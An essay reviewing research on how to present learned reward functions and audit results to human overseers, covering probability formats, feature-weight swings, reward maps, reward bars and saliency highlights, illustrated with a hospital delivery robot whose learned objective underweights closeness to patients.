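Researchers still disagree about why natural frequencies help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that human minds evolved to deal with counts of events. A rival account, examined in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, explains the benefit by the number of mental steps a problem requires. Both accounts support doing the last step for the reader of an audit report by printing "18 of the 67 flags are real".

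The full table should go with that sentence, because the 27% holds only for objectives with a similar error rate. If the objective reversed 200 of the 1,000 comparisons and the warning kept the same two rates, it would flag 180 reversals and 40 sound comparisons, and 82% of the flags would be correct.

An overseer who expects 90% of flags to be real might count 67 flags, assume about 60 reversals, and reject a fairly good objective. Or they might check a few flags, find that most are false, and stop looking, even though a flag raises the chance of a reversal from 2% to 27%. Both errors are predictions, because the participants in these experiments solved problems about illness and other everyday matters and did not audit a learned objective.

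### "1 in X" and changing denominators

The auditor could also write that the objective reverses 1 in 50 preferences, which is accurate and short but probably a poor choice. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that a chance seems larger, or more worrying, as "1 in X" than as a percentage or a rate such as 20 in 1,000. Sixteen findings showed the effect, some of them only under certain conditions, and six did not. The paper found no reliable difference between percentages and rates in how large a chance seemed.

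These studies measured how big a chance felt but had no standard for how big it should feel, so they cannot show that readers of "1 in 50" are too worried and readers of "2%" are right. But if two formats for the same number produce different levels of concern, an overseer comparing two objectives, one described in each format, may prefer one for no good reason. Bonner and colleagues judge the effect small but consistent and advise against the "1 in X" format.

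The format also makes rates harder to compare, which may matter more to an overseer choosing between two versions of a system. If one version reverses 1 in 50 preferences and another reverses 1 in 40, the second is worse even though 40 is smaller than 50. The same rates written as 20 and 25 in 1,000 are easy to put in order, and one subtraction gives the difference of 5 in 1,000.

The health evidence supports this rewriting, at least for arithmetic. In four of the five findings that Benda and colleagues reviewed on calculating with differences, people did better with rates per 100 or per 1,000 than with percentages or "1 in X". Ancker and colleagues found that people calculate more accurately when denominators match. The results are mixed for looking up a figure, and one large study of drug information found that percentages worked better than rates.

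Bonner and colleagues add that people understand and remember small denominators such as 100 better than large ones such as 10,000. This can conflict with the advice to use the same denominator for figures that readers will compare. An auditor reporting 20 reversals in 1,000 and 1 dangerous reversal in 1,000 could shorten the first to 2 in 100, but should keep 1,000 for both so that readers can compare them.

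### "Twice as often"

Suppose retraining raises the rate of reversed preferences from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. An engineer could truthfully write that the new objective reverses preferences twice as often, or that it reverses one more in every thousand. "Twice as often" is a relative difference, the new rate divided by the old one. Subtracting the old rate from the new one gives the absolute difference, 0.1 percentage points.

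People will probably react more strongly to the relative version. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed health studies and found 17 comparisons of relative risk reductions with absolute figures. In 14 of them, people were more willing to act when they saw the relative figure, such as "halves the risk", than when they saw the absolute one, such as "lowers the risk from 10% to 5%". People also thought the treatment was more effective when they saw the relative figure.

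The evidence that absolute figures are better for calculation is weaker. It comes from two findings in the first part of the same review, in which people worked out the size of a difference more accurately from a pair of percentages than from a baseline and a relative reduction. The reviewers also found weak evidence that relative figures are better for picking the most effective of several treatments. An overseer ranking five candidate objectives might therefore do well with relative figures, but would need absolute ones to decide whether the best candidate is good enough.

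"Twice as often" is uninformative without a baseline, since it describes both a change from 1 to 2 in 1,000 and a change from 200 to 400 in 1,000. The relative figure also depends on which outcome the writer counts. In the retraining example, reversals rise by 100%, while preserved preferences fall from 999 to 998 in 1,000, a drop of about 0.1%. A writer could therefore choose the first figure to make the new objective look bad or the second to support its release.

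Whether the change is acceptable depends on how often the system acts, so neither the relative nor the absolute figure is enough to decide. If the robot makes 200 trips a day and each involves one such choice, one more reversal per 1,000 means one extra wrong choice every five days. For a chatbot that gives ten million answers a day, the same increase would mean 10,000 extra errors a day. A report could give both rates with the same denominator, followed by the expected number of extra errors per day, so that the overseer does not have to calculate it. The health studies suggest that readers would understand such a report better than "twice as often", but those studies did not test information about preferences.

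### Icon arrays and the cases they leave out

Here are the 67 flags from the audit as an icon array, with the real reversals filled in:

```
■■■■■■■■■■ ■■■■■■■■□□
□□□□□□□□□□ □□□□□□□□□□
□□□□□□□□□□ □□□□□□□□□□
□□□□□□□
```

The reader can see without arithmetic that most flags are false. A picture of only the 18 filled squares would still be accurate, but the reader would have nothing to compare them with.

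Benda and colleagues found strong evidence from health studies that when pictures leave out the unaffected cases, differences between two risks look larger and make people more inclined to act. For single risks, Ancker and colleagues count five highly credible findings in which the chance seemed larger without the unaffected cases, although several other findings showed no difference. In one credible study, people calculated better when the picture included the unaffected cases.

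A full icon array can instead make a chance seem smaller than a number does. This happened in about half of the relevant comparisons of the two formats, and in the rest they did not differ. Drawing all 1,000 comparisons with 20 coloured in might therefore make the objective's faults look minor. This would be a serious drawback if those 20 included the robot's choice to pass close to patients, because an array shows every case at the same size, however harmful it is.

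Designers can reduce both risks by printing the numbers next to the array. Adding a full array to a rate such as 20 in 1,000 did not change how large the chance seemed. In three findings, people calculated differences better from numbers and graphics together than from numbers alone, though this benefit may be limited to people used to reading graphs. Some evidence also suggests that an icon array makes a "1 in X" statement seem less alarming.

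Icon arrays have some of the best results of any format for questions like the one about flags, but not in every study. Cui and colleagues describe an experiment in which most fourth-grade children could solve such problems with icon arrays. They also describe a study of the mammography problem in which only 20% of participants answered correctly and visual aids did not significantly improve results. In that study, 89% of participants said they had used the pictures, though some found them confusing and relied on the text alone.

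## Lists and charts of feature weights

An overseer who checks preferences one at a time may never check the pair of routes that exposes the robot's defect. A table of all the weights covers every pair at once, because with a linear reward the weights and feature values determine every route's total. The delivery robot's table has three rows: −5 per spill, −0.1 per second of travel and −0.05 per second close to people. The table is complete, accurate and quick to print, but people can easily misread it by mistaking the size of a weight for the importance of the feature.

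### Weights depend on units and ranges

On a bar chart where the bar for spills is 10 centimetres long, the bar for travel time is 2 millimetres long and the bar for closeness is 1 millimetre. The closeness bar would be 8 millimetres long with the weight the staff wanted, so the error appears only as a small difference in a bar that is much shorter than the one for spills either way. The chart also makes it look as if the robot would do almost anything to avoid a spill, but it would accept one to save 51 seconds.

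Changing the units changes the chart but not the robot's behavior. If the engineer measures time in minutes, the weight on travel becomes −6, the weight on closeness becomes −3, and the bar for travel is now longer than the one for spills.

Swings do not have this problem. Multiplying each weight by its feature's range cancels the units, so every swing is in points of reward.

| Feature | Learned weight | Range | Learned swing | Intended swing |
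|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spills | −5 per spill | 0 to 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Travel time | −0.1 per second | 60 to 120 s | 6 | 6 |
| Time close to people | −0.05 per second | 0 to 30 s | 1.5 | 12 |

As a chart, with one block per point:

```
Spills        learned   █████
              intended  █████
Travel time   learned   ██████
              intended  ██████
Close to      learned   █▌
people        intended  ████████████
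```

The staff wanted closeness to have the largest effect of the three features, but the robot has learned to give it the smallest. People can see this without doing arithmetic.

Engineers face the same difficulty in their own algorithms. To find features that demonstrators neglected, Merker and colleagues measure how much each feature varies across demonstrations. The raw variance is hard to interpret because a spread that is wide for one feature may be normal for another. They therefore simulate many robots, some that pursue a given feature and some that ignore it, and compare the observed variance with the variance each kind produces. A person reading a weight also needs something to compare it with, and the range is the simplest thing to offer.

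The range has to come from the place where the robot will work. The nearly empty corridors of the demonstrations caused the error, and a range taken from them would also hide it. Time close to people might run only from 0 to 3 seconds there, so the learned swing would be 0.15 and the intended one 1.2. Both are so far below the 6 points for travel time that an overseer could reasonably ignore the difference.

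A swing also measures a feature's largest possible effect, which may be very different from its usual effect. If only one trip in a hundred involves any risk of a spill, spills will rarely decide the route, despite their swing of 5. To show this, an engineer could simulate a few hundred trips and report, for each feature, how often ignoring it would change the robot's route.

### How people handle ranges when they set weights

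Decision analysts have known about a similar problem since the 1970s. They help people choose between options such as cars or job offers by scoring each option on several attributes and adding up the weighted scores. Often the worst option on an attribute gets 0 and the best gets 10. The right weight then depends on how far apart the worst and the best are. If the price range halves, the weight on price should halve too, relative to the other weights.

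*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the example of a car buyer who sets weights without considering how much the cars differ on each feature. The buyer gives 70% of the weight to price and 10% each to fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, but the scale stretches this $200 gap to the full ten points. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins, scoring 7 out of 10, although it is the worst or joint worst on everything except price. Fully correcting the weights for range cuts the weight on price to about 18%, and the most expensive car, an Accord, then wins by 8.2 to 1.8.

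Most people make only part of this correction. Monat's review uses an index that is 0 when people ignore the range and 1 when they adjust for it fully. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) reports experimental values between 0.17 and 0.75, with an average of 0.34. In five of the six experiments by Beattie and Baron that Monat cites, the range did not affect the weights.

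The usual remedy is swing weighting, in which people rate the whole change in each feature from its worst value to its best. In the hospital, an analyst would have the staff imagine the worst possible trip, which takes 120 seconds, including 30 close to people, and ends in a spill. The staff would then pick the feature they would most like to change from its worst value to its best. That change gets 100 points, and they rate the others against it. Staff with the intended weights would give 100 to closeness, 50 to travel time and about 42 to the spill. The robot's own weights, converted in the same way, are 25 for closeness, 100 for travel time and 83 for the spill.

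*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared swing weighting with direct ratings of importance and trade-offs between attributes. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not respond to the range. The other two methods helped, but people still adjusted less than they should. Monat puts the index at 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. With an index of 0.62, the car buyer's weights would still wrongly favor the Cavalier over the Accord, by 5.1 to 4.9.

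People may not be making a mistake here. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, also found that the range had little effect on weights. They suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind when they rate importance, so they see no reason to change their ratings when the available options are close together. Monat concludes that analysts should leave people's weights alone and change the scales instead. The ends of each scale would be the best and worst values a person can realistically imagine, such as $4,000 and $6,000 for a large television. Televisions at $5,050 and $5,200 would then score 4.75 and 4 instead of 10 and 0. Fischer prefers scales fitted to the available options, because a very wide scale can make real differences between them too small to see.

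In all these experiments, people set the weights themselves, whereas the overseer reads weights that a machine has set. Readers will probably judge a weight by how important the feature seems in general, even if a column next to the weights shows each feature's range. If people do not adjust properly for range when an analyst leads them through the task, they probably won't multiply two columns in their heads. The designer should multiply each weight by its feature's range and print the result, called the swing.

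The disagreement between Monat and Fischer also matters for this display. A nurse who imagines a busy ward at visiting time will misjudge a swing that an engineer calculated for the night shift. The display should therefore show the range next to the swing, in words the nurse would use, such as "from an empty corridor to visiting hour".

People can spot the defect from the swings only if they know roughly what the swings should be. The table above lists the intended swings, but an engineer wouldn't normally have those numbers, and one who did could have entered them directly instead of having the robot learn them. The staff can produce approximate values by going through swing weighting before they see what the robot has learned. Their answers will be imperfect, for the reasons Fischer gives, but should be accurate enough to reveal the eightfold error in the robot's closeness weight.

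Trade-offs can present the same weights without any range. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. One trade-off for the robot is "it will spend one more second close to people to save just over half a second of travel." Hospital staff can object to that immediately. But trade-offs are also hard to judge, as Keeney's list of 12 frequent mistakes suggests, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from three with three features to 190 with twenty.

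### Signs, overlapping features and misleading names

Even a correct chart of swings can mislead if it shows only sizes. If the robot had learned +0.05 for closeness instead of −0.05, the bar would be the same length, but the robot would gain points by staying near people. Watching it on the three routes would not reveal this, because route A would score −6, B −10.9 and C −14.5, the same order as before. The wrong sign would change the robot's choice only between routes that are otherwise about equal, where it would pick the crowded one. A table with plus and minus signs is better than a video for showing an error like this.

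The sign of a weight also depends on how the engineer defined the feature. A negative weight on "time close to people" and a positive weight on "distance from people" both encourage the robot to keep away from people. A reader who skims the definition can get the effect backwards, so it seems safer to write the effect out, as in "loses 0.05 points for every second close to people".

A subtler problem arises when features rise and fall together, because different weights can then fit the same training data. Suppose the robot's reward also includes distance travelled, and the robot always moved at one metre per second during training. Each trip's time in seconds then equalled its distance in metres. A weight of −0.1 on time and zero on distance would fit the training data, but so would −0.3 on time and +0.2 on distance, because both pairs add up to −0.1. With the second pair, the table appears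 to show a robot that likes long routes, even though its behaviour on every training trip was the same as with the first.

The odd +0.2, which an overseer might dismiss as a quirk of the fitting, would start to matter if the hospital bought a faster motor. At two metres per second, a 100-metre trip takes 50 seconds. It scores −5 under the first set of weights and −15 + 20 = 5 under the second. A 200-metre trip would score 10 under the second set, so the robot would score higher by taking longer routes.

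Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, start from the problem that several reward functions can fit the same observations, and a system may learn one that people did not intend. A table of weights shows only the one it learned. For features that varied together in training, the engineer could add a line with their combined effect ("each extra 10 metres at normal speed lowers the score by 1 point") and a warning that the data cannot separate their individual effects.

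A feature's name can also mislead people when its weight is right. Say the robot has the intended −0.4 for closeness, but the feature counts only the seconds it spends within half a metre of someone, while the staff assume it means within two metres. If route A passes people at a distance of one metre, the robot records no time close to them, and A scores −7. Route B takes 110 seconds and scores −11 at best, so the robot takes route A, even though the table shows the intended weight. The staff could spot the problem only from the feature's definition, which would ideally include an example of what does and does not count.

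Finally, a table has no row for a feature that the robot lacks. If nobody gave the robot a measure of noise, it will rattle past sleeping patients, and the table will have no noise weight to question. Overseers may well miss the gap. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, report that when listing their objectives, people facing important decisions of their own often leave out up to half of those they later recognise as important. A printed table could make this worse by suggesting that only the listed features are worth discussing. Staff could quickly write their own list before seeing the table, then look for anything without a row.

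### What happened when people read reward functions

The best direct evidence on these displays comes from *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), in which Sanneman and Shah carried out the comparison of formats they had proposed in 2021. They grouped ways of explaining a reward by the type of information each gives, then tested a broad range of them in experiments with human participants. The reward functions varied in complexity, meaning the number of features. The researchers measured how well participants understood the reward, how much workload they reported and how they rated the explanation.

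Direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity. The next best for understanding was abstraction, in which the researchers grouped related features by hand and explained the groups.

As the number of features grew, workload rose and understanding fell. Workload was also higher when people saw all or nearly all of the reward. When the reward was complex, abstractions were associated with lower workload, and people rated them more favourably. So there is no reason to simplify the delivery robot's three rows, but there is a case for grouping features when a list is long.

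The tests may have somewhat favoured direct information. For some of the measures that Sanneman and Shah had proposed, people have to say which features count and how much. A table of weights shows this directly, while viewers of a video have to work it out. The participants also had to learn the robot's objective but not judge it. A display that helps people learn the objective probably helps them judge it too, because people who misread a weight can't object to its real value, but the study did not test this.

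Sanneman's 2023 thesis describes further experiments that varied how many tasks people did at once and how many robots shared the work. Abstractions again looked like a promising compromise between completeness and workload, but the results also showed that the feature groups have to suit the domain, the context and the person. This seriously limits the use of a single set of groups for every reader.

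### How much detail to show

Hand-made groups depend on the judgment of whoever makes them. Sanneman and colleagues (2024) tried to generate them automatically with the information bottleneck, a method from information theory for throwing away detail while keeping what matters for a prediction. In their study, the method sorts items, such as the squares of a grid, into groups so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

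I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z)

X is the item, Y is its reward, and Z is the group in which the reader sees it. The first term measures, in bits, how much the group reveals about the reward. The second term measures the display's complexity, which is how much the group reveals about the item's identity. β sets the penalty on complexity, so a higher β produces fewer, larger groups.

Suppose, for example, that a grid has four squares with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, −0.6 and −0.8. If a reader sees only the groups, their best guess for each square's reward is the average for its group. Distortion is the average squared error of these guesses.

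| Display | Groups | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 0.9, 0.7, −0.6, −0.8 | 0 bits | 0.57 |
| Similar rewards together | 0.9, 0.7 / −0.6, −0.8 | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| Unlike rewards together | 0.9, −0.8 / 0.7, −0.6 | 1 bit | 0.57 |
| Every square separate | 0.9 / 0.7 / −0.6 / −0.8 | 2 bits | 0 |

Two well-chosen groups remove nearly all the error. A bad choice of groups adds the same complexity but is no more informative than using a single group, because both groups have an average of 0.05.

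The researchers used bad groupings as well as good ones to separate the effects of detail and distortion, because with good groupings alone, more detail would always have meant less distortion. They produced the bad groupings by running the method on the wrong target. For the grid, the method predicted a square's column or row, which gave stripes that had little to do with the rewards. For the colour task, in which the reward depended on how blue a colour was, it predicted how red the colour was. Three targets and five levels of detail made 15 possible displays for each reward function.

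In each of the two surveys, 45 people gave usable answers. Each person saw one display for each of two reward functions, so each display had only about three readers. The study can therefore show a trend across displays but not which display is best.

In the grid task, higher distortion was strongly associated with lower scores. On a grid where the reward faded steadily with distance from the best square, distortion correlated at −0.97 with feature ranking and −0.63 with best demonstration, which scores the route a person plans. A model fitted to both this grid and the random one predicts that raising distortion by 0.1 lowers the best-demonstration score by about 0.22, out of a maximum of 1.

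Workload rose with the amount of detail. The same analysis predicts a workload of about 80 points on the study's scale for a display with one group, and about 34 more for each additional bit. Four groups of equal size need two bits, so their predicted workload is about 147. In the colour task, the prediction starts at 156, so even the plainest colour display seems to have taken more effort than a grid map with four groups. This comparison is rough because different people did the two tasks.

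The high starting point may partly explain why better groupings did not reliably improve the routes people planned in the colour task. The paper points to the extra step of matching samples to colours and to luck, since some people with completely uninformative displays still guessed the best path.

These explanations have different consequences for a designer. If luck was the problem, better groupings may have helped people plan, but the test was too easy to show it. The fitted slope was in that direction, at about half its size in the grid task, but it was not significant. If the extra step was the problem, a good grouping is of limited use until it appears on the routes themselves. A list of weights always requires this step, because the reader has to apply the numbers to an actual corridor.

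There is some evidence that smooth rewards are easier to group than irregular ones. The link between distortion and feature ranking was stronger on the steadily fading grid than on the random one, and slightly stronger for the smoother of the two colour rewards. Weights on named features are probably closer to the random case, because a list has no equivalent of neighbouring squares that share a region on a map, and two features with similar weights may have nothing else in common.

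Cutting detail is safest when the designer already knows which facts matter for the decision. An engineer who trims a list of weights does not know which weight is wrong, and so could remove it from the list.

### What grouping can hide

Grouping the delivery robot's features by topic would hide its weak penalty on crowding patients. Spills and closeness would fall under "safety", and travel time alone under "speed". The learned swings add up to 6.5 for safety and 6 for speed. Nearly all of the 6.5 comes from the penalty on spills, which is sound, and the intended total for safety is 17. An overseer could still easily approve of the robot, because it appears to put safety slightly ahead of speed.

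The information bottleneck would avoid that group because it tends to group similar numbers, but it would create a different problem. Suppose the robot also has features for waiting for lifts, with a swing of 1.2, and sharp turns, with a swing of 1.8. Together with closeness, at 1.5, they form a natural group of "minor factors" with an average swing of 1.5. The distortion within the group is only 0.06, so the display is excellent by that measure. The overseer sees that minor factors have little influence and has no reason to ask what they are.

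A display with low distortion can still hide the one place where the learned objective departs from what the staff want, because distortion measures how closely the display matches the learned objective. This made no difference to participants in the 2024 study, who only had to understand the reward they were given.

Charts of the "top five features" have the same weakness. Features that demonstrators neglected tend to get weights that are too small, so a chart that shows only the largest weights will usually leave them out. Such a chart can help readers spot a weight that is much too large, but it rarely reveals one that is much too small.

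Engineers still have to leave some features out when there are hundreds of them. Merker and colleagues use a language model to rate how relevant each feature is to the task before the robot asks anyone about it. They argue that asking about irrelevant features wastes people's limited attention and lowers the quality of their feedback. Selecting by relevance is safer than selecting by learned weight, because a feature can pass the filter even when the robot has learned to ignore it. But a feature that the language model wrongly rates as irrelevant would still be left out.

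A designer could also let the staff choose which features stay visible by naming them before seeing the display. Each named feature would get its own row, however small its learned swing. The rest could go into groups that list their members and show the largest and smallest swing in each. In the hospital, everyone would name closeness to people, so its swing of 1.5 would have its own row, as would the 6 for travel time. This is a proposal based on the evidence above, and it would fail for any feature the staff forgot to name.

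### Reward models with several named scores

Chatbot reward models have no short list of weights, but some come fairly close by scoring each answer on several named qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combining the scores into a total. An overseer can see each score and how much it contributes. Sanneman and colleagues suggest simplified explanations of language models' rewards as future work, and named scores are an obvious place to start.

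From the experiments with grids and robots, we can only predict how people would read these weights. The most likely mistake is again to treat a feature's weight as its importance. If correctness scores nearly always fall between 3.5 and 4 while verbosity scores run from 0 to 4, a weight of 1 on correctness can move the total by 0.5 points, and a weight of 0.3 on verbosity can move it by 1.2. Someone reading the weights would think correctness matters more than three times as much as verbosity. Showing each feature's swing, the amount it can move the total, would correct that impression, provided the engineer calculated the swings on the kinds of questions users ask.

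The feature names are harder to trust here than they are for the robot. A sensor can measure "seconds within half a metre of a person", and an engineer can check the measurement. A score called "correctness" is the output of a neural network trained on people's ratings, and it may partly reflect how confident or well organised an answer sounds. The scores also overlap, since longer answers often contain more correct statements, so a system with a small weight on verbosity may still prefer longer answers. Some models choose new weights for each question, and their average weights can describe a balance that the system seldom uses. An overseer would need to see how the weights vary between kinds of question, which again raises the problem of how much one person can take in.

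## Maps, highlights and bars that show reward case by case

An engineer can run the learned objective on particular cases and draw the results, so readers don't have to apply a table of weights themselves. This also works for a reward model, because the engineer only needs to give it cases and record its scores.

| Display | What the engineer computes | What the reader sees | Step it helps with most |
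|---|---|---|---|
| Reward map | The reward for each place, or for each move between places | A floor plan coloured by reward | Reading off what the objective rewards |
| Highlights, or saliency map | How much the score changes when a word, pixel or object changes | The input, with its influential parts coloured | Reading off which features count |
| Reward bars | The future reward expected from each action, split by type | A bar for each type of reward, for each action | Inferring what the system will do |

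The overseer still has to make the comparison with what the staff want.

### A correct map that misleads

Suppose the delivery robot can go from the lift to a ward either through a day room full of patients or along a back hall. The six arrows show the only moves it can make, and each arrow's number is the reward for that move.

```
lift ────(−5)───▶ day room ──(−1)───▶ ward
  │                                     ▲
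(−1)                                  (−1)
  ▼                                     │
hall 1 ──(−1)───▶ hall 2 ────(−1)───▶ hall 3
```

The day room route totals −6 and the hall route −4, so the robot takes the hall. Here is another map of the same floor:

```
lift ────(+3)───▶ day room ──(−9)───▶ ward
  │                                     ▲
(−4)                                  (+2)
  ▼                                     │
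hall 1 ──(−1)───▶ hall 2 ────(−1)───▶ hall 3
```

This robot behaves exactly like the first one because its routes still total −6 and −4, even though its rewards seem to encourage going among patients and discourage using the hall.

The second map is the first one after potential-based shaping. The engineer gives every place a number Φ, called its potential, and changes the reward for each move:

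new reward = old reward + γΦ(next place) − Φ(current place)

The discount factor γ is 1 here, so later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The day room has a potential of 8, each part of the hall has −3, and the lift and the ward have 0. The robot gains 8 points when it enters the day room and loses them when it leaves. Over a whole trip, only the potential of the starting place is left, and the robot cannot change where it starts. Ng, Harada and Russell published the general result in 1999. Jenner and Gleave (2022) explain in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that shaping never changes which behaviour is best, whatever the layout of the environment.

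Learned rewards may well contain terms like these. Jenner and Gleave point out that people reward incremental progress, so their choices between short clips can reflect a shaped reward even when they only want the system to reach the goal. An overseer will probably assume that a place's colour shows whether the robot seeks or avoids it. If so, some will reject sound objectives because the map looks alarming, but this prediction is untested.

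Jenner and Gleave propose simplifying the reward before drawing it. Their program searches for the potentials that give the simplest equivalent reward. One version makes the rewards as small as possible on average, so that most are close to zero, and another avoids jumps between successive rewards. They tested the program on ten-by-ten grids, where they had used shaping to obscure simple rewards, such as one point for reaching a corner. Each time, it recovered a reward close to the original.

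Simplification worked less well on learned rewards. On the grids, rewards learned from comparisons still looked noisy after simplification, and rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the intended ones. Shaping could not account for the remaining noise, so the paper treats it as probably a real error in what the system learned, which an overseer would want to see.

The study tested no readers, so its claim that simplified rewards are easier to understand rests on the researchers' own inspection of the maps. They warn that shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so two systems trained on equivalent rewards may behave differently.

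In the hospital, the sizes of the six rewards add up to 10 on the first map and 20 on the second, so the program would choose the first. It could also simplify further, to an equivalent map with −2 for entering the day room and 0 everywhere else, or one with +2 for entering hall 1 and 0 everywhere else. Both show at a glance which way the robot will go. However, the −2 looks like a penalty for disturbing patients and the +2 looks like a bonus for a detour, and neither map shows the original −5 that the staff might want to check. Printing the simplified map next to the original seems safer than replacing the original.

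### Reward now and reward later

Even without shaping, a map can mislead a reader who mistakes one quantity for another. Engineers often map a place's value, the total reward the system can still collect from there. They may also report action values, which add the reward for the next move to the value of the place it leads to.

| Quantity, on the first map | Day room | Hall 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for entering from the lift | −5 | −1 |
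| Value after arriving | −1 | −3 |
| Action value of going there from the lift | −6 | −4 |

On a value map the day room looks better than the hall because it is one move from the ward. Someone who mistook this for a reward map would conclude that the robot is rewarded for entering crowded rooms. A plain label such as "points for entering" or "points still to come" might prevent the mistake.

Action values are the best of the three for predicting behaviour, since the robot picks the action with the highest value. Shaping also doesn't change the gaps between the action values at a given place, because it shifts them all by the same amount, so the hall leads by 2 points on both maps.

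### Bars that split a decision

Reward bars divide an action value by type of reward, so that people can see why one action beats another. Sanneman and Shah class them with demonstrations of behaviour, not with lists of weights, because each set of bars belongs to an action. For the robot's choice between routes A and B, the bars would look like this:

```
Route A   travel time    ███████        −7
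          near people    █              −1
Route B   travel time    ███████████    −11
          near people                   −0.1
```

Route A saves 4 points on travel and loses only 0.9 for passing close to patients. The bars already include the multiplication that people tend to skip when they read a chart of global weights. They make the defect very clear, but only if someone thinks to compare these two routes.

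The axis can still distort the comparison. If each total is a single bar and the axis starts at −7, route B's bar is about four times as long as route A's. With the axis at zero, it is only 1.4 times as long. Reward totals have no natural zero, so zero isn't the right starting point either. Bars for the differences (4 points in A's favour on travel, 0.9 against A on closeness) avoid the problem.

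A bar can also hide a rare but serious outcome, because an action value is an average over possible futures. A spill bar of −0.5 may represent a one-in-ten chance of losing 5 points, but the chart doesn't show the −5. Readers will probably expect a loss of about 0.5, when the robot will actually lose either nothing or 5 points.

The most detailed test of bars and highlights is by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants followed a system through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. At each decision, the system had to attack one of four quadrants of the map, and participants predicted its target before seeing what it did. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars and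 one saw both.

The bars split the predicted future score into six types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. The researchers made the saliency maps by altering one property of an object at a time, for example turning a friend into an enemy, and colouring the objects by how much each prediction changed.

At the end, participants described how the system made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for four basic concepts, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors. People who saw both saliency maps and bars scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). With the groups pooled, people who had seen bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012). People who had seen saliency maps also tended to score higher, but this trend was weaker (p = 0.086). The scoring may have favoured the bars somewhat, because one of the basic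 concepts was that the system tries to maximise its score, and the bars show scores. Of the 46 people who mentioned this concept, 36 had seen the bars.

The results for prediction were much less encouraging, as no display was consistently best and no group improved over the session. On four of the 14 decisions, at least three quarters of the people without an explanation predicted correctly, so a display could add little. On three others, people with both displays did worst and people with neither did best. In one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the system would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both displays tried to account for everything they had seen.

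At another decision, everyone who had seen only bars predicted wrongly. They seem to have missed how much the system's own health mattered, which the saliency maps could have shown them. But participants always predicted each decision before seeing its explanation, so the study tested whether they could apply earlier explanations to a new case. An overseer looking at the bars for routes A and B has an easier job, because those bars already show which route the system will choose.

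People who saw both displays also took longer at every decision than the extra time each display added on its own would predict. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten in the other three groups combined. A longer report on the research, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), describes the mental load as disproportionately high.

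The bars also exposed a fault in the system's predictions rather than in its reward function. The system predicted heavy losses from harming friendly units even when it attacked enemies. It had learned its predictions while making occasional random moves, some of which hit friendly units, and the predictions still included those accidents after the random moves stopped. Only eight participants noticed, all of whom had seen the bars. Someone who mistakes the bars for the reward function might try to fix a fault like this by changing weights that were correct.

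### Later studies of reward bars

Later experiments confirm that bars help people work out a system's priorities. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, analysed answers from 127 people who judged simulated drivers and 159 who judged systems playing Pacman. Participants said which of two rewards a system prioritised, or whether it treated them equally. In both experiments, people who saw still images with bars did better than people who watched clips. One driver's rewards were fairly close, at 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Success rates for that driver were 44% and 55% in the two groups with bars, and 18% and 26% in the two with clips.

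The researchers acknowledge that this test suited the bars very well. For Pacman, they had worked out the correct answers partly from the same predicted scores that the bars display. They could not rely on the points in the reward function, because a normal pill earns the fewest points but pills are so numerous that a system without special weights mainly goes for them. The number of opportunities matters here as a feature's range does in a swing.

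Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added a video that shows what would have happened if the driver had taken its second-best action. With 115 people in four groups, the share of correct comparisons was 0.45 for bars, 0.42 for these videos, 0.64 for both together and 0.31 for ordinary clips alone. A second experiment, in which 49 people used all three explanations, gave almost the same results.

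The paper describes bars alone and videos alone as better than guessing. But its sample question has two possible answers, so guessing would get half of such questions right. If all the questions were like that, only the combination of bars and videos clearly beat guessing. In the second experiment, 53% of people ranked this combination last, and one of them called it "too confusing".

Working out a system's priorities is different from deciding whether it is fit for use. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested whether another kind of display, images altered so that the system would act differently, helps with that decision. People who saw these images understood the systems' strategies better but were no better at choosing a suitable system for a given task. No comparable test of reward bars seems to exist, so the bars' good results on priorities should not count as evidence that they lead to better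 approvals.

### Highlights read as reasons

A highlight shows that changing part of the input would change the score. Readers can easily mistake this for a reason and think the system gave a high score because it valued the highlighted thing. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) describes how people come to make such claims. They see a pattern of highlights and some behaviour, then reason backwards to a concept that could explain both.

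The concept may be wrong even when the highlights are accurate. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models on simple image-based games and examined them with saliency maps. In one game, the system should get a point for reaching and covering a goal block. The maps suggested that the reward model relied almost entirely on the image after the move, even though the correct rule also requires the image before it. The researchers guessed that the model gave a point whenever no goal was visible.

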